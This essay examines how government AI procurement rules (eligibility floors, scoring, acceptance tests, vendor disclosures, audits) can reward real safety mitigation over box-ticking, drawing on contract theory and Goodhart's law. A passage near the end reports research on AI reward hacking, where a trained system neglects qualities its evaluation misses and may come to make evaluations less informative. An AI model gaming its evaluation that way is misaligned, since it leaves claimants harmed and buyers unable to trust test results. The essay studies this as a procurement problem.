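# Procurement rules for AI safety: can they reward real mitigation instead of box-ticking?

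## How a government buys AI, and what a contract can and cannot reach

Public procurement is the buying that governments and state-owned companies do, from school buses to consultants' hours. It accounts for roughly 12% of GDP and 29% of government spending in OECD member countries, according to the OECD's *What is Public Procurement?* A growing part of it is AI. US federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Public bodies often cannot build these systems themselves. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), a study based on interviews with city employees, found that five of the seven US cities it covered had no capacity to develop AI in-house.

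The public body that buys an AI system (the buyer) depends on a firm (the vendor) that knows far more about how the system behaves and how often it goes wrong. The vendor may have blind spots too, if it licensed the underlying model from another company. The buyer's leverage is its money. Whether that money can get it a safer system, rather than just more safety paperwork, depends on when in the purchase it can make payment depend on safety, and on what it can find out and prove by then.

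### Where money can hang on safety

A full competitive purchase goes through specification, eligibility, award, acceptance, performance and renewal. Official lists divide the process differently but cover much the same activities.

At the specification stage, the buyer writes down what it wants, and if it leaves safety out, it will struggle to insist on it later. The US Defense Department wanted Maven, a program that uses AI to pick out potential targets in geospatial imagery, quickly, so it funded the program without well-defined requirements. Officials told GAO that they then could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding performance metrics before they award follow-on contracts.

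At the eligibility stage, the buyer sets floors, which are pass-or-fail requirements that a vendor must meet to compete. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) lists examples that suit AI: a function for overriding the system, logging, and an interface that explains its recommendations. A vendor that misses a floor loses its chance at the whole contract, but one that far exceeds it gets nothing more than one that barely meets it.

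At award the buyer ranks the remaining bids with a scoring rule, an announced formula that combines price and quality into one number. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* describes a past technology purchase in which ten city employees each marked every proposal from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to compare marks and invite their top three vendors for a live demonstration. Safety can earn points at this stage, and those points can decide who wins the contract. But the buyer is mostly scoring promises. The cities in the study had to sign before they could access systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to test what vendors offer before choosing, as far as practicable,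 but that takes people who know what to test. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they struggled to write effective evaluation factors for a system that helps assess veterans' benefit claims because they lacked technical expertise.

Acceptance is the first moment when payment can depend on how the delivered system behaves. The buyer tests it on realistic cases, ideally with the staff who will use it, and pays or switches it on only if it passes. For independent evaluations, the Office of Management and Budget sensibly requires agencies to use test data that they have defined, that resemble the data in real use, and that the vendor cannot access. But officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet.

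During performance, the months or years in which the system handles real cases, the buyer can pay by results, keep back part of the price (a holdback), or claim money after a failure, but only if the contract allows it, and often it does not. The Federal Emergency Management Agency was short of time, so it bought a tool for drafting disaster-planning documents through an existing contract. Officials told GAO that they therefore could not require the vendor to test the tool after award. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) had already listed thin monitoring after award among the government's main weaknesses in buying AI, under an earlier set of federal rules.

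Renewal may involve the most money of all, since a vendor that loses it loses every later year of income. But lock-in, the cost of moving to another vendor once a system is in use, makes the threat of leaving less believable. Renewal can also be a long way off. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses contracts in California, Florida and Utah and finds some that span a decade or more.

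A lot of government AI doesn't go through these stages. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes tools that city employees bought on a purchasing card because the price fell below the threshold for competitive bidding, and new AI features that vendors added to existing contracts without notice. Palantir gave the New Orleans police predictive software for free, and because no money changed hands, the gift never triggered the city's usual checks. A government can't score bids if it runs no tender, or hold back payment if it negotiates no contract.

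### Two vendors with the same policy

Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI assistant that handles claims and recommends whether to pay them. The agency worries that the assistant will wrongly refuse people, so it asks for human review.

Vendor A files a policy, signed by a senior manager, that requires a trained reviewer to approve every refusal and the software to log each approval. In practice, its reviewers have ninety seconds per claim and approve nearly every refusal. Vendor B files the same policy but gives reviewers time to open the claimant's file. It also mixes in claims where it already knows the software's recommendation is wrong, counts how many of those the reviewers catch, and changes the staffing or the review screen when the count falls.

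Vendor B is doing substantive mitigation, meaning work that lowers the probability or size of harm from the system as people use it. Vendor A is box-ticking, or proxy compliance, meaning that it meets the visible requirement but leaves out mitigation that would be worth its cost. A vendor that declines to spend $5m to prevent $3m of expected harm is therefore not box-ticking, even if the refusal looks bad in the press.

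Vendor A has what *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls "fictional human oversight", meaning that someone is in the loop on paper but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to stop anything. The paper proposes testing whether reviewers can actually change outcomes, which is close to what Vendor B does. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a similar gap in a real benefits system. It examines the public register entry for Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers. The entry stresses that the caseworker has the final say. One participant in the study pointed out that a register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers use that say, such as whether they are short of time, or reluctant to disagree when each departure from the tool's advice requires a written justification for quality-assurance staff to check. If the caseworker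 misses an error, an eligible person can lose their benefits.

Human review can work, and researchers can measure how well. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that people, even untrained ones, significantly reduced the false matches made by commercial face recognition software. It also found that under stricter security settings the software made fewer errors, but reviewers became worse at spotting those that remained. A catch rate measured on one configuration may therefore not hold on another, and a vendor's accurate figure for last year's version may be out of date.

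Review that works also costs more than a policy, and better management won't change that. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that meaningful oversight takes up the time and attention that agencies adopted the AI to save. It also calls human review incoherent for many of the tasks that general-purpose AI now does, because the reviewer would need to do the same analysis that the system is automating. That is probably too strong for benefit claims, where a reviewer can open the file and compare it with the rules. But the time that review takes still creates a real difference in cost between A and B.

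There is also a limit on what the vendor can deliver. In the invented case the vendor employs the reviewers, but when they are the agency's own caseworkers, as with Avola, the vendor controls the interface and the agency controls the workload. Abbasi and colleagues warn of oversight that is "technically present but practically unusable", and give poor interface design and excessive time pressure as causes. A contract can make the vendor fix the interface, but the agency itself may be causing the time pressure.

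### What the buyer cannot see

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and works back to the rules that would produce it. The designer has to choose rules that give a decent result even though the participants hold private information and act in their own interest.

The Nobel Prize's plain-language account, *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, gives the example of a piano sale. Erika owns the piano, Peter might want it, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Erika does better by asking for more than her true value and Peter by offering less than his, so they sometimes fail to trade even though both would have gained. A better bidding procedure can reduce these failures, but none can capture every worthwhile trade as long as both are free to walk away, so the designer's job is to keep the number of missed trades low.

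A vendor bidding for an AI contract knows at least two kinds of things that the buyer does not. Hidden information covers facts that exist before anyone signs, such as the assistant's real error rate or what good review would cost this firm. Hidden action covers what the vendor does after signing, such as whether it gives reviewers ninety seconds or ten minutes. Hidden action creates a temptation to cut corners, which economists call moral hazard.

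If the buyer could see how the vendor reviews and write it into the contract, it could get proper review by paying enough more for it than for sham review. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) lists the ways this can fail. The buyer may not observe the vendor's action at all. It may observe the action but be unable to describe it fully in advance, for example because a clause would have to define "conscientious". Or it may manage both and still be unable to convince a court. A contract can make payment depend only on what is verifiable, meaning provable to a court or arbiter. If an agency official visits the review room and comes away sure that the staff are rubber-stamping, the vendor still gets paid unless the official can prove it.

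Any rule the buyer picks then has to meet two constraints. The incentive constraint requires that mitigating pay the vendor at least as well as not mitigating. The participation constraint requires that the vendor prefer taking the contract to walking away; in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), it means that taking part should leave nobody worse off. The two can conflict, since a ruinous fine for sloppy review gives a strong incentive but may leave the buyer with no bidders. Documentation requirements may also deter firms from bidding, and *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of vendors' self-reports, included interview questions on that possibility.

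### A $10m contract

In this example, the agency pays $10m for the benefits assistant. A serious failure, such as a wave of wrongful refusals that the agency must find and correct, costs the public $20m. Mitigation costs the vendor $1m, and the paperwork costs the same whether or not the vendor does any mitigation.

| | Without mitigation | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Price the vendor receives | $10m | $10m |
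| Vendor's spending on mitigation | $0 | $1m |
| Chance of a serious failure over the contract | 20% | 5% |
| Expected cost to the public | $4m | $1m |

The expected cost of failure is its probability times its size, which is 0.20 × $20m = $4m without mitigation and 0.05 × $20m = $1m with it. Mitigation costs $1m and saves the public an expected $3m, so the expected net gain for everyone combined is $2m.

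If the agency judges a vendor on paperwork alone, the vendor will not do the work, because it receives $10m either way and keeps an extra $1m by skipping it. The incentive constraint therefore fails by $1m. This can happen without bad intent, as long as neither the vendor nor its competitors bear the $20m. The example is a case of a broader result by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, which *Contract theory* (2016) summarises: when quality is hard to write into a contract, a private contractor's incentive to cut costs is typically too strong.

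Paying more does not help by itself either. If the agency raises the price to $11m to cover the cost of mitigation, an honest vendor breaks even on the work and a dishonest one keeps another $1m as profit. The extra money eases the participation constraint but does nothing for the incentive constraint, because the vendor gets it whether or not it mitigates. To satisfy the incentive constraint, the vendor must expect to receive at least $1m more if it mitigates than if it doesn't.

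Waiting to see whether the system fails is a weak substitute. Suppose the agency starts with a 50% estimate that the vendor mitigated the risk. If the contract ends without a serious failure, that probability rises only to about 54%, because a vendor that did nothing still has an 80% chance of avoiding one. A failure is stronger evidence, raising the probability that the vendor skipped the work to 80%, but by then the harm has happened.

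These figures make the buyer's job look easier than it is. Nobody signing a real contract knows that the chances are 20% and 5%, and estimating them is a large part of the difficulty. The $10m price is also high. The Federation of American Scientists puts the median value at about $1m in a dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts. At that size, the mitigation would cost as much as the whole contract, even though the people affected might be harmed just as much.

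Still, the example limits how much a rule can cost. Mitigation is worth $3m to the public, and the buyer will have to cover the vendor's $1m somehow, since a firm that cannot recover its costs won't bid. That leaves $2m for everything else a rule might require: testers, auditors, and the premium vendors charge for carrying risk. Which rules make the $1m worth spending for the vendor, and how much of the remaining $2m do they cost the buyer?

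## What vendors supply when they vouch for themselves

The cheapest way for a buyer to compare bidders is to send them all the same questions, which doesn't require hiring a tester or an auditor. Governments have now collected enough answers for researchers to read them in bulk.

### A form with 23 questions

The best evidence on AI vendors concerns the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about topics such as intended use, training data, performance and governance. It comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public-sector organisations formed in 2023 to share tools for buying AI. Hundreds of vendors use the form, partly because the coalition expects one from any vendor that wants to join or to sell to its members. The coalition runs a searchable registry of completed forms. Its reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, so each government has to judge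 the quality of the answers.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* draws on 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and about 20 hours of interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two reviewers with expertise in AI evaluation scored the forms separately, then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point scale published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, on which a 1 means little or no relevant information and a 3 means specific, substantive information.

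Vendors did best at explaining what their product is for. Sixteen of the 39 forms got full marks on intended use and its limits, while 22 got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote that it had collected its images "with proprietary methods", and another that its data were diverse, open-source and from the internet, which could describe almost any system. Ten forms got the middle score on training data, usually because they named a type of data, such as government web pages, without saying whose. Many vendors left the box for their responsible-AI strategy blank, pasted in a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

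Performance answers were worse. Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number for it. No form got full marks, which required describing the test method, the results, who ran the tests and when the vendor repeats them. A typical middling answer, from the maker of an office chatbot, reported 79.5% precision against a target of 90% but did not describe the test questions. Another vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". A city can't tell from that whether the product would answer 90% of its own residents' questions correctly. It can't compare two such vendors either, because none of them used a public test set. Some vendors gave business results instead, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time, which are useful to a buyer but don't measure errors.

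One vendor wrote that it manages algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". In the invented benefits case, Vendor A and Vendor B could both truthfully write that sentence. They differ in how many of the software's mistakes their reviewers catch, and only Vendor B has measured this.

The scores measure how much vendors wrote down. The reviewers didn't test any products or check whether the answers were true, so a vendor with excellent safeguards would score badly if it filled out the form carelessly. An agency should therefore be cautious about concluding from a blank answer that a vendor skipped the mitigation. Suppose that 60% of vendors that skip the mitigation would leave the performance question blank, and so would 50% of vendors that do the work. If the agency starts with a 50% estimate that a vendor skipped the work, a blank answer raises it to only about 55%. Those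 rates are invented, but the interviews give good reason to think careful vendors also leave things out.

### Why a careful vendor might write little

Many vendors treated the form as an advertisement. The registry works as a catalogue, and for a small company the form may be the first thing a potential customer reads. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. That helps explain phrases such as "revolutionize government operations" in a document meant to help with due diligence. Some buyers encourage this. A finance specialist at a small city told the researchers that how the AI works didn't matter to them, only how it solves the problem.

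Vendors also assumed that anything they told an agency could end up with a competitor, because freedom-of-information laws let outsiders request government records. One said it would leave its methods off the form because "that's our edge". Fears about intellectual property and public records were strongest among smaller firms, which have no legal department to ask.

Some vendors don't know the answer. Many build on another company's model and can't see what data that company trained it on. Several suggested that the form offer a standard list of common models to pick from.

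A confidential channel to the buyer would ease vendors' fear of competitors, but it wouldn't help a vendor that lacks the information itself. In that case, the buyer would have to question the model's developer or test the product. Neither trade secrets nor a secretive supplier explains the missing performance results very well, because a vendor can test its own product no matter who trained the underlying model, and an error rate reveals little about how the product works. A likelier reason is that a poor result can lose a sale, while a vague answer seems to carry no penalty.

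The researchers still defend the form as a way to start a conversation. A privacy specialist at one agency told them that a vendor had given an honest, imperfect answer because it felt safe with the agency and knew the question wasn't a trap. An agency can also use a vague answer to decide what to ask next, for example what the "mandatory human review" consists of. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certification on FactSheets alone, and local governments not to use them for rigorous technical evaluation. For that evaluation, they recommend adding independent audits, pilots and system tests.

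That is sensible advice, but the evidence for conversation is weaker than the evidence against the form. It comes from interviews with people who were already active in the coalition and are probably more cooperative than most. Nobody measured whether agencies learned more after talking to vendors. A conversation also helps only if someone at the agency can recognise a bad answer, and the researchers used expert reviewers partly because they doubted procurement staff could judge the technical claims.

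### Compulsory disclosure in New York City

No law compels a vendor to answer the FactSheet well. A legal duty with daily fines might work better, and New York City has tried one. Its Local Law 144 covers private employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

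The audits report impact ratios. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 breaks the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use to spot possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for these documents in late 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The 391 employers came mostly from a list of firms that hire Cornell University graduates. The students and researchers found audits from 18 of them and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

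The missing audits may reflect mass defiance, but the study can't show it. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides whether its own hiring meets that test, so two firms with identical software can reach opposite answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. A missing audit might mean that the firm has no such tool, that it has one and considers it exempt, or that it is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the firms that comply but not those that don't.

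An employer also has a reason to keep a bad audit private, since publishing it could give evidence to someone suing for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost much more. Auditors in a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, though auditors said many of the tools on the market, if not most, break that rule. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The researchers could not find out why, and the firm may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

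AI developers' own promises leave a similar gap. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) describes how the White House secured eight commitments from 15 leading AI companies in 2023. The companies promised to make sure products are safe before release, secure their models and earn the public's trust until regulation covers the same issues. But the July version covered only generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so it applied to no model then on the market. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording but still defined the scope by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. An outsider who finds no record of safety testing for a later model must therefore establish whether that model is more powerful "overall" before concluding that the company broke its promise.

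### What the published audits contain

A longer search in New York, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), took hundreds of hours and found more documents, with 44 reports containing 116 audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old results were lost. The researchers could match only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 with a successor in 2024.

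The audits often had too much missing data to support a conclusion. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of them, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group, which they concede is unlikely. If those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would still be 28%.

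About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few real records. In at least one audit, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, so they would be roughly equal for every group no matter how the tool treated real people. The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from other firms that use the same tool, so its audit might include few or none of its own applicants. For the benefits agency, that would be like receiving an error rate measured on another state's claims.

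One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone. Employers may be picking lenient auditors, but the documents don't show whether they are. Some published results were unfavorable, with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. That is a larger share than the nine in 386 from the earlier study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a single audit contains many ratios.

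None of this shows whether hiring in New York became fairer. Wright and colleagues concluded that the law's design makes it impossible for researchers to know whether it is reducing discrimination, increasing it or making it harder to monitor. Similarly, a government that requires AI vendors to publish annual audits can get those audits and still be unable to tell whether anyone is safer.

### When someone checks

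Poor answers would matter less if someone read them critically. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined how New York City enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the city agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

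The agency was also waiting for complaints, but when state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached it. The agency had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its intake system was catching them, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An official who saw so few complaints and one problem in 32 reviews could easily have concluded that the law was working.

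The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a late-November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. The biggest case in the briefing is a $131.5m settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay, so it is too early to say what the new staff will do about hiring software.

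The Pentagon began with stricter rules for vendors that vouch for themselves. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must put in place 110 security controls from a federal standard. They score themselves, post the score in a government database and affirm it every year, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*. Lying is risky because the Justice Department investigates alleged non-compliance under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*.

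Even so, the Pentagon decided it wanted outside verification. In 2020 it introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors have the controls their contracts require. The first phase began in November 2025 and relied mostly on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, the second phase would have required contractors to hold a certificate from an accredited outside assessor to win many contracts involving sensitive information.

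On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program before it took effect, but kept the self-assessments, according to Wakeman (2026), *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. It also told contracting officers to remove outside-certification requirements from contracts that already had them, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. During the pause, the government will check some contractors itself.

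The official reason was cost. The Pentagon called the burden "often prohibitive", especially for small firms, and the Small Business Administration cited compliance costs approaching $600,000 for an individual company. Assessor capacity was also a problem. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026), citing a GAO report, reports that as of December 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms for roughly 80,000 contractors that needed the certificate (about 870 contractors per firm).

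Contracts already required the 110 controls, so a contractor that had them in place would pay only for the assessment and supporting evidence. If the $600,000 cost figure includes installing the controls, part of it pays for work the contractor already owed. In that case, the complaint about expensive certification also suggests that some firms had not done the work, though the figure doesn't show how many.

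Outside checks at that price would suit only some AI contracts. In the $10m benefits contract, $600,000 would be less than a third of the $2m left after paying for mitigation. In a $1m contract, around the median in the state data, it would be more than half the price.

The Pentagon made the pause formal on 3 September 2026. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department had received over 1,100 responses from industry and that more than half of respondents supported the pause. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that Davies also wanted the programme to depend less on checks at a single point in time. This criticism is fair, since a certificate can go out of date as soon as a contractor changes its systems. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force leading the reform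 outlined short- and medium-term steps in late October.

A summer survey suggests how contractors reacted to the pause, and unlike the New York studies it covers spending on protection as well as paperwork. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2% of respondents already had the outside certificate or were still working towards certification, while about 20% had paused their spending on it. Across various kinds of cybersecurity spending, between 75% and 84% reported no change. If contractors had been buying security only to impress an assessor, more of them might have cut back. But many still answer to larger contractors that want the certificate, and the pause was only weeks old. The survey also came from Redspin, itself a certification assessor, and again relied on contractors' reports about themselves.

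## Why meeting the minimum is the profitable choice

A vendor that submits a complete form but a weak safeguard may be careless, or it may be responding sensibly to the way the buyer pays. Two pieces of economic theory explain how payment can have this effect. One, from 1991, concerns a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. The other, from July 2026, concerns AI vendors, who also decide how much evidence about their systems others can get.

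### Where the effort goes

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Some teachers also cheat. In 1989, one in Greenville, South Carolina, gave students the answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

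In their model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden of working depends on the total, so attending to one task makes it harder to attend to the others. The employer can measure only some of the tasks. Raising the pay for one of those may get more work overall, but it also pulls effort away from the tasks the employer can't measure. Economists call this problem multitasking, as Prendergast (1999) explains in a survey of research on incentives.

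Suppose the vendor of the benefits assistant has 100 staff-days a month to divide between raising the assistant's score on the agency's test and finding wrongful refusals among real claims. The agency can measure only the test score. Suppose also that both kinds of work are equally valuable to the public, and that the results of each grow with the square root of the days spent, so early days achieve more than later ones. The vendor has some motive of its own to do both well, such as pride or fear of a scandal, so it starts by splitting the days evenly.

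Then the agency adds a bonus for the test score. If the bonus doubles what the vendor gains from a better score, the vendor shifts days to the test until one more day earns the same on either task, which happens at 80 days on the test and 20 on refusals. A bonus twice as large moves the split to 90 and 10. In the table, results without a bonus equal 100.

| Bonus for test score | Days on test | Days on refusals | Test score | Result on refusals | Value to the public |
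|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate | 80 | 20 | 126 | 63 | 95 |
| Twice as large | 90 | 10 | 134 | 45 | 89 |

With the larger bonus, the agency sees the score rise by a third while the assistant gets worse for the public. The bonus could still be worthwhile if it also persuaded the vendor to work more days. To make up the loss, the vendor would need to work 11% more at the 80/20 split and 25% more at 90/10.

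Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out how strong the bonus should be. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, their formula comes down to this:

best rate for the measured task = value of the measured task − (value of the unmeasured task × displacement)

Displacement is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose an extra day on the test is worth $3,000 to the public, a day on refusals is worth $4,000, and each extra day on the test displaces half a day on refusals. The best bonus is then $3,000 − 0.5 × $4,000 = $1,000 for each extra day on the test, a third of what that day is worth on its own. If each extra day on the test displaces a whole day on refusals, the formula gives −$1,000, and the agency should offer no bonus. Any bonus should be smaller for a worker who dislikes risk, because luck also affects the measure.

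Displacement can also be negative, because doing one task sometimes makes another easier. If the vendor has to log every case in which a reviewer overrules the software, the agency can check the log and the vendor can use it to find errors more easily. The agency can pay for such work with little concern that it will crowd out other work.

In the paper's starkest result, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This is the paper's explanation for why such bonuses are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where the work is more standard and buyers can specify and monitor quality. The paper also acknowledges another explanation, that homeowners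 often change their plans and a deadline clause would lapse. Prendergast predicts more generally that complex jobs will mostly lack explicit performance pay.

An agency should therefore be careful with a bonus for, say, claims processed per day, but a plain fixed price isn't necessarily safe either. In the model, fixed pay works for the homeowner because the contractor will do some work without a bonus and is happy to divide it as the homeowner asks. A firm that can save $1m by skipping the mitigation has a reason not to do it, and weak incentives only protect the care a vendor already takes.

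Dividing the work differently may help more. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong performance pay, and the harder-to-measure tasks to another. The benefits agency could pay the software vendor partly by results and hire a separate team on a fixed fee to review refusals. It would also need a contract term requiring the vendor to fix the problems the reviewers find.

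### When the measure parts from the goal

A vendor with a single task can still satisfy the measure without serving the buyer. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that when pay depends on something other than the employer's real objective, the contract will generally fall short of the best possible one, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

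Suppose the agency pays the vendor for a low rate of successful appeals. The vendor can lower that rate by deciding claims correctly, or by writing refusal letters so confusing that few people appeal. The rate may have tracked accuracy quite well when no vendor's income depended on it. Once income does depend on it, the agency needs to know whether the cheapest way to lower the rate also helps claimants.

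This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first put forward in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy. His original wording, repeated in Goodhart (2006), was that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's essay on audits of British universities, popularized the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

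The popular version of Goodhart's law is too sweeping. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the true goal plus a gap. They find that the effect on the goal of pushing the measure to extremes depends on how often the gap takes extreme values. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) add a benign form in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the goal and the gap are independent, both follow bell curves, and the goal's variance is four times the gap's, then about 80% of an extreme score reflects real quality. If the gap can occasionally be enormous while real quality can't, an extreme score mostly reflects the gap.

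A written safety plan probably belongs in the second group, because a good consultant can write an excellent one for almost any firm. A consultant has less room to help with a test on claims the vendor has never seen. Majka and El-Mhamdi also note that their analysis has no adversary. A vendor looking for the cheapest way to score well will widen the gap on purpose, so the benign form is a best case for a buyer.

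The AI product can respond to the measure too. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. They prove that if a system responds at all to the evaluation it is trained against, and the evaluation misses at least one quality that matters, the system will put too little effort into the qualities missed. The shortfall shrinks if an unmeasured quality improves along with a measured one. A vendor that trains its assistant on cases like the agency's test could therefore get a product that neglects whatever the test leaves out, even if nobody at the firm intended that.

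Employers often add their own judgement to a flawed measure. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) show in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that better objective measures can sometimes justify giving judgement more weight, because they make the relationship more valuable and leave the firm less tempted to break its promise to reward work it judges to be good. Public agencies have a harder time using such promises, because courts can't enforce them and a losing bidder may challenge a decision based on an official's impression.

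Wang and Huang also distinguish working around a fixed evaluation from making the evaluation less informative. They only conjecture that AI systems will do the second as they become more capable. Vendors can already make evaluations less informative, because they often control the logs, the test access and the right to publish results.

### A vendor that controls its own evidence

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, build that control into a model. The vendor chooses auditability, t, which runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how easily others can check the system, and mitigation, e, which is how far the vendor lowers the probability of harm. The buyer adopts the system if and only if t reaches a floor, then chooses how closely to monitor it, m. If harm follows, a regulator can penalise the vendor only when there is evidence.

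The probability of evidence is p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where α and β set how much auditability and monitoring each contribute. Both raise p, and each extra bit raises it by less. If the buyer adopts, the vendor's payoff is:

payoff = B − ½kₜt² − ½kₑe² − F × (θ − e) × (p + Δ)

B is the contract's value to the vendor. The next two terms are the costs of auditability and mitigation, scaled by kₜ and kₑ, and each cost rises faster the more the vendor does. The last term, the expected penalty, is the size of the penalty F times the remaining probability of harm, θ − e, times the vendor's exposure, p + Δ. Here θ is the probability of harm with no mitigation, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent auditors whom the vendor can't exclude.

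The vendor's most profitable choice is to be exactly as auditable as the minimum requires. Below the minimum, it loses the benefit B. At the minimum, it gets all of B, and any further auditability costs money and makes penalties more likely without earning it anything more. The buyer monitors a little less when the vendor is more auditable, but Burnat and Davidson show that the total probability of evidence still rises.

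Mitigation follows a different rule:

e = (F ÷ kₑ) × (H + Δ), up to a maximum of θ

H is slightly larger than p because it includes an extra benefit to the vendor. When a vendor mitigates more, the buyer has less to worry about and monitors less, which lowers the vendor's exposure a little further. Under this rule, the vendor mitigates in proportion to the penalty it expects. In the $10m contract, where mitigation cuts the probability of a serious failure by 15 percentage points, mitigation is profitable for the vendor only if 15% × the probability of evidence × the penalty is at least $1m. The penalty would have to be about $33m, more than three times the price of the contract, with a 20% chance of evidence, and about $11m with a 60% chance.

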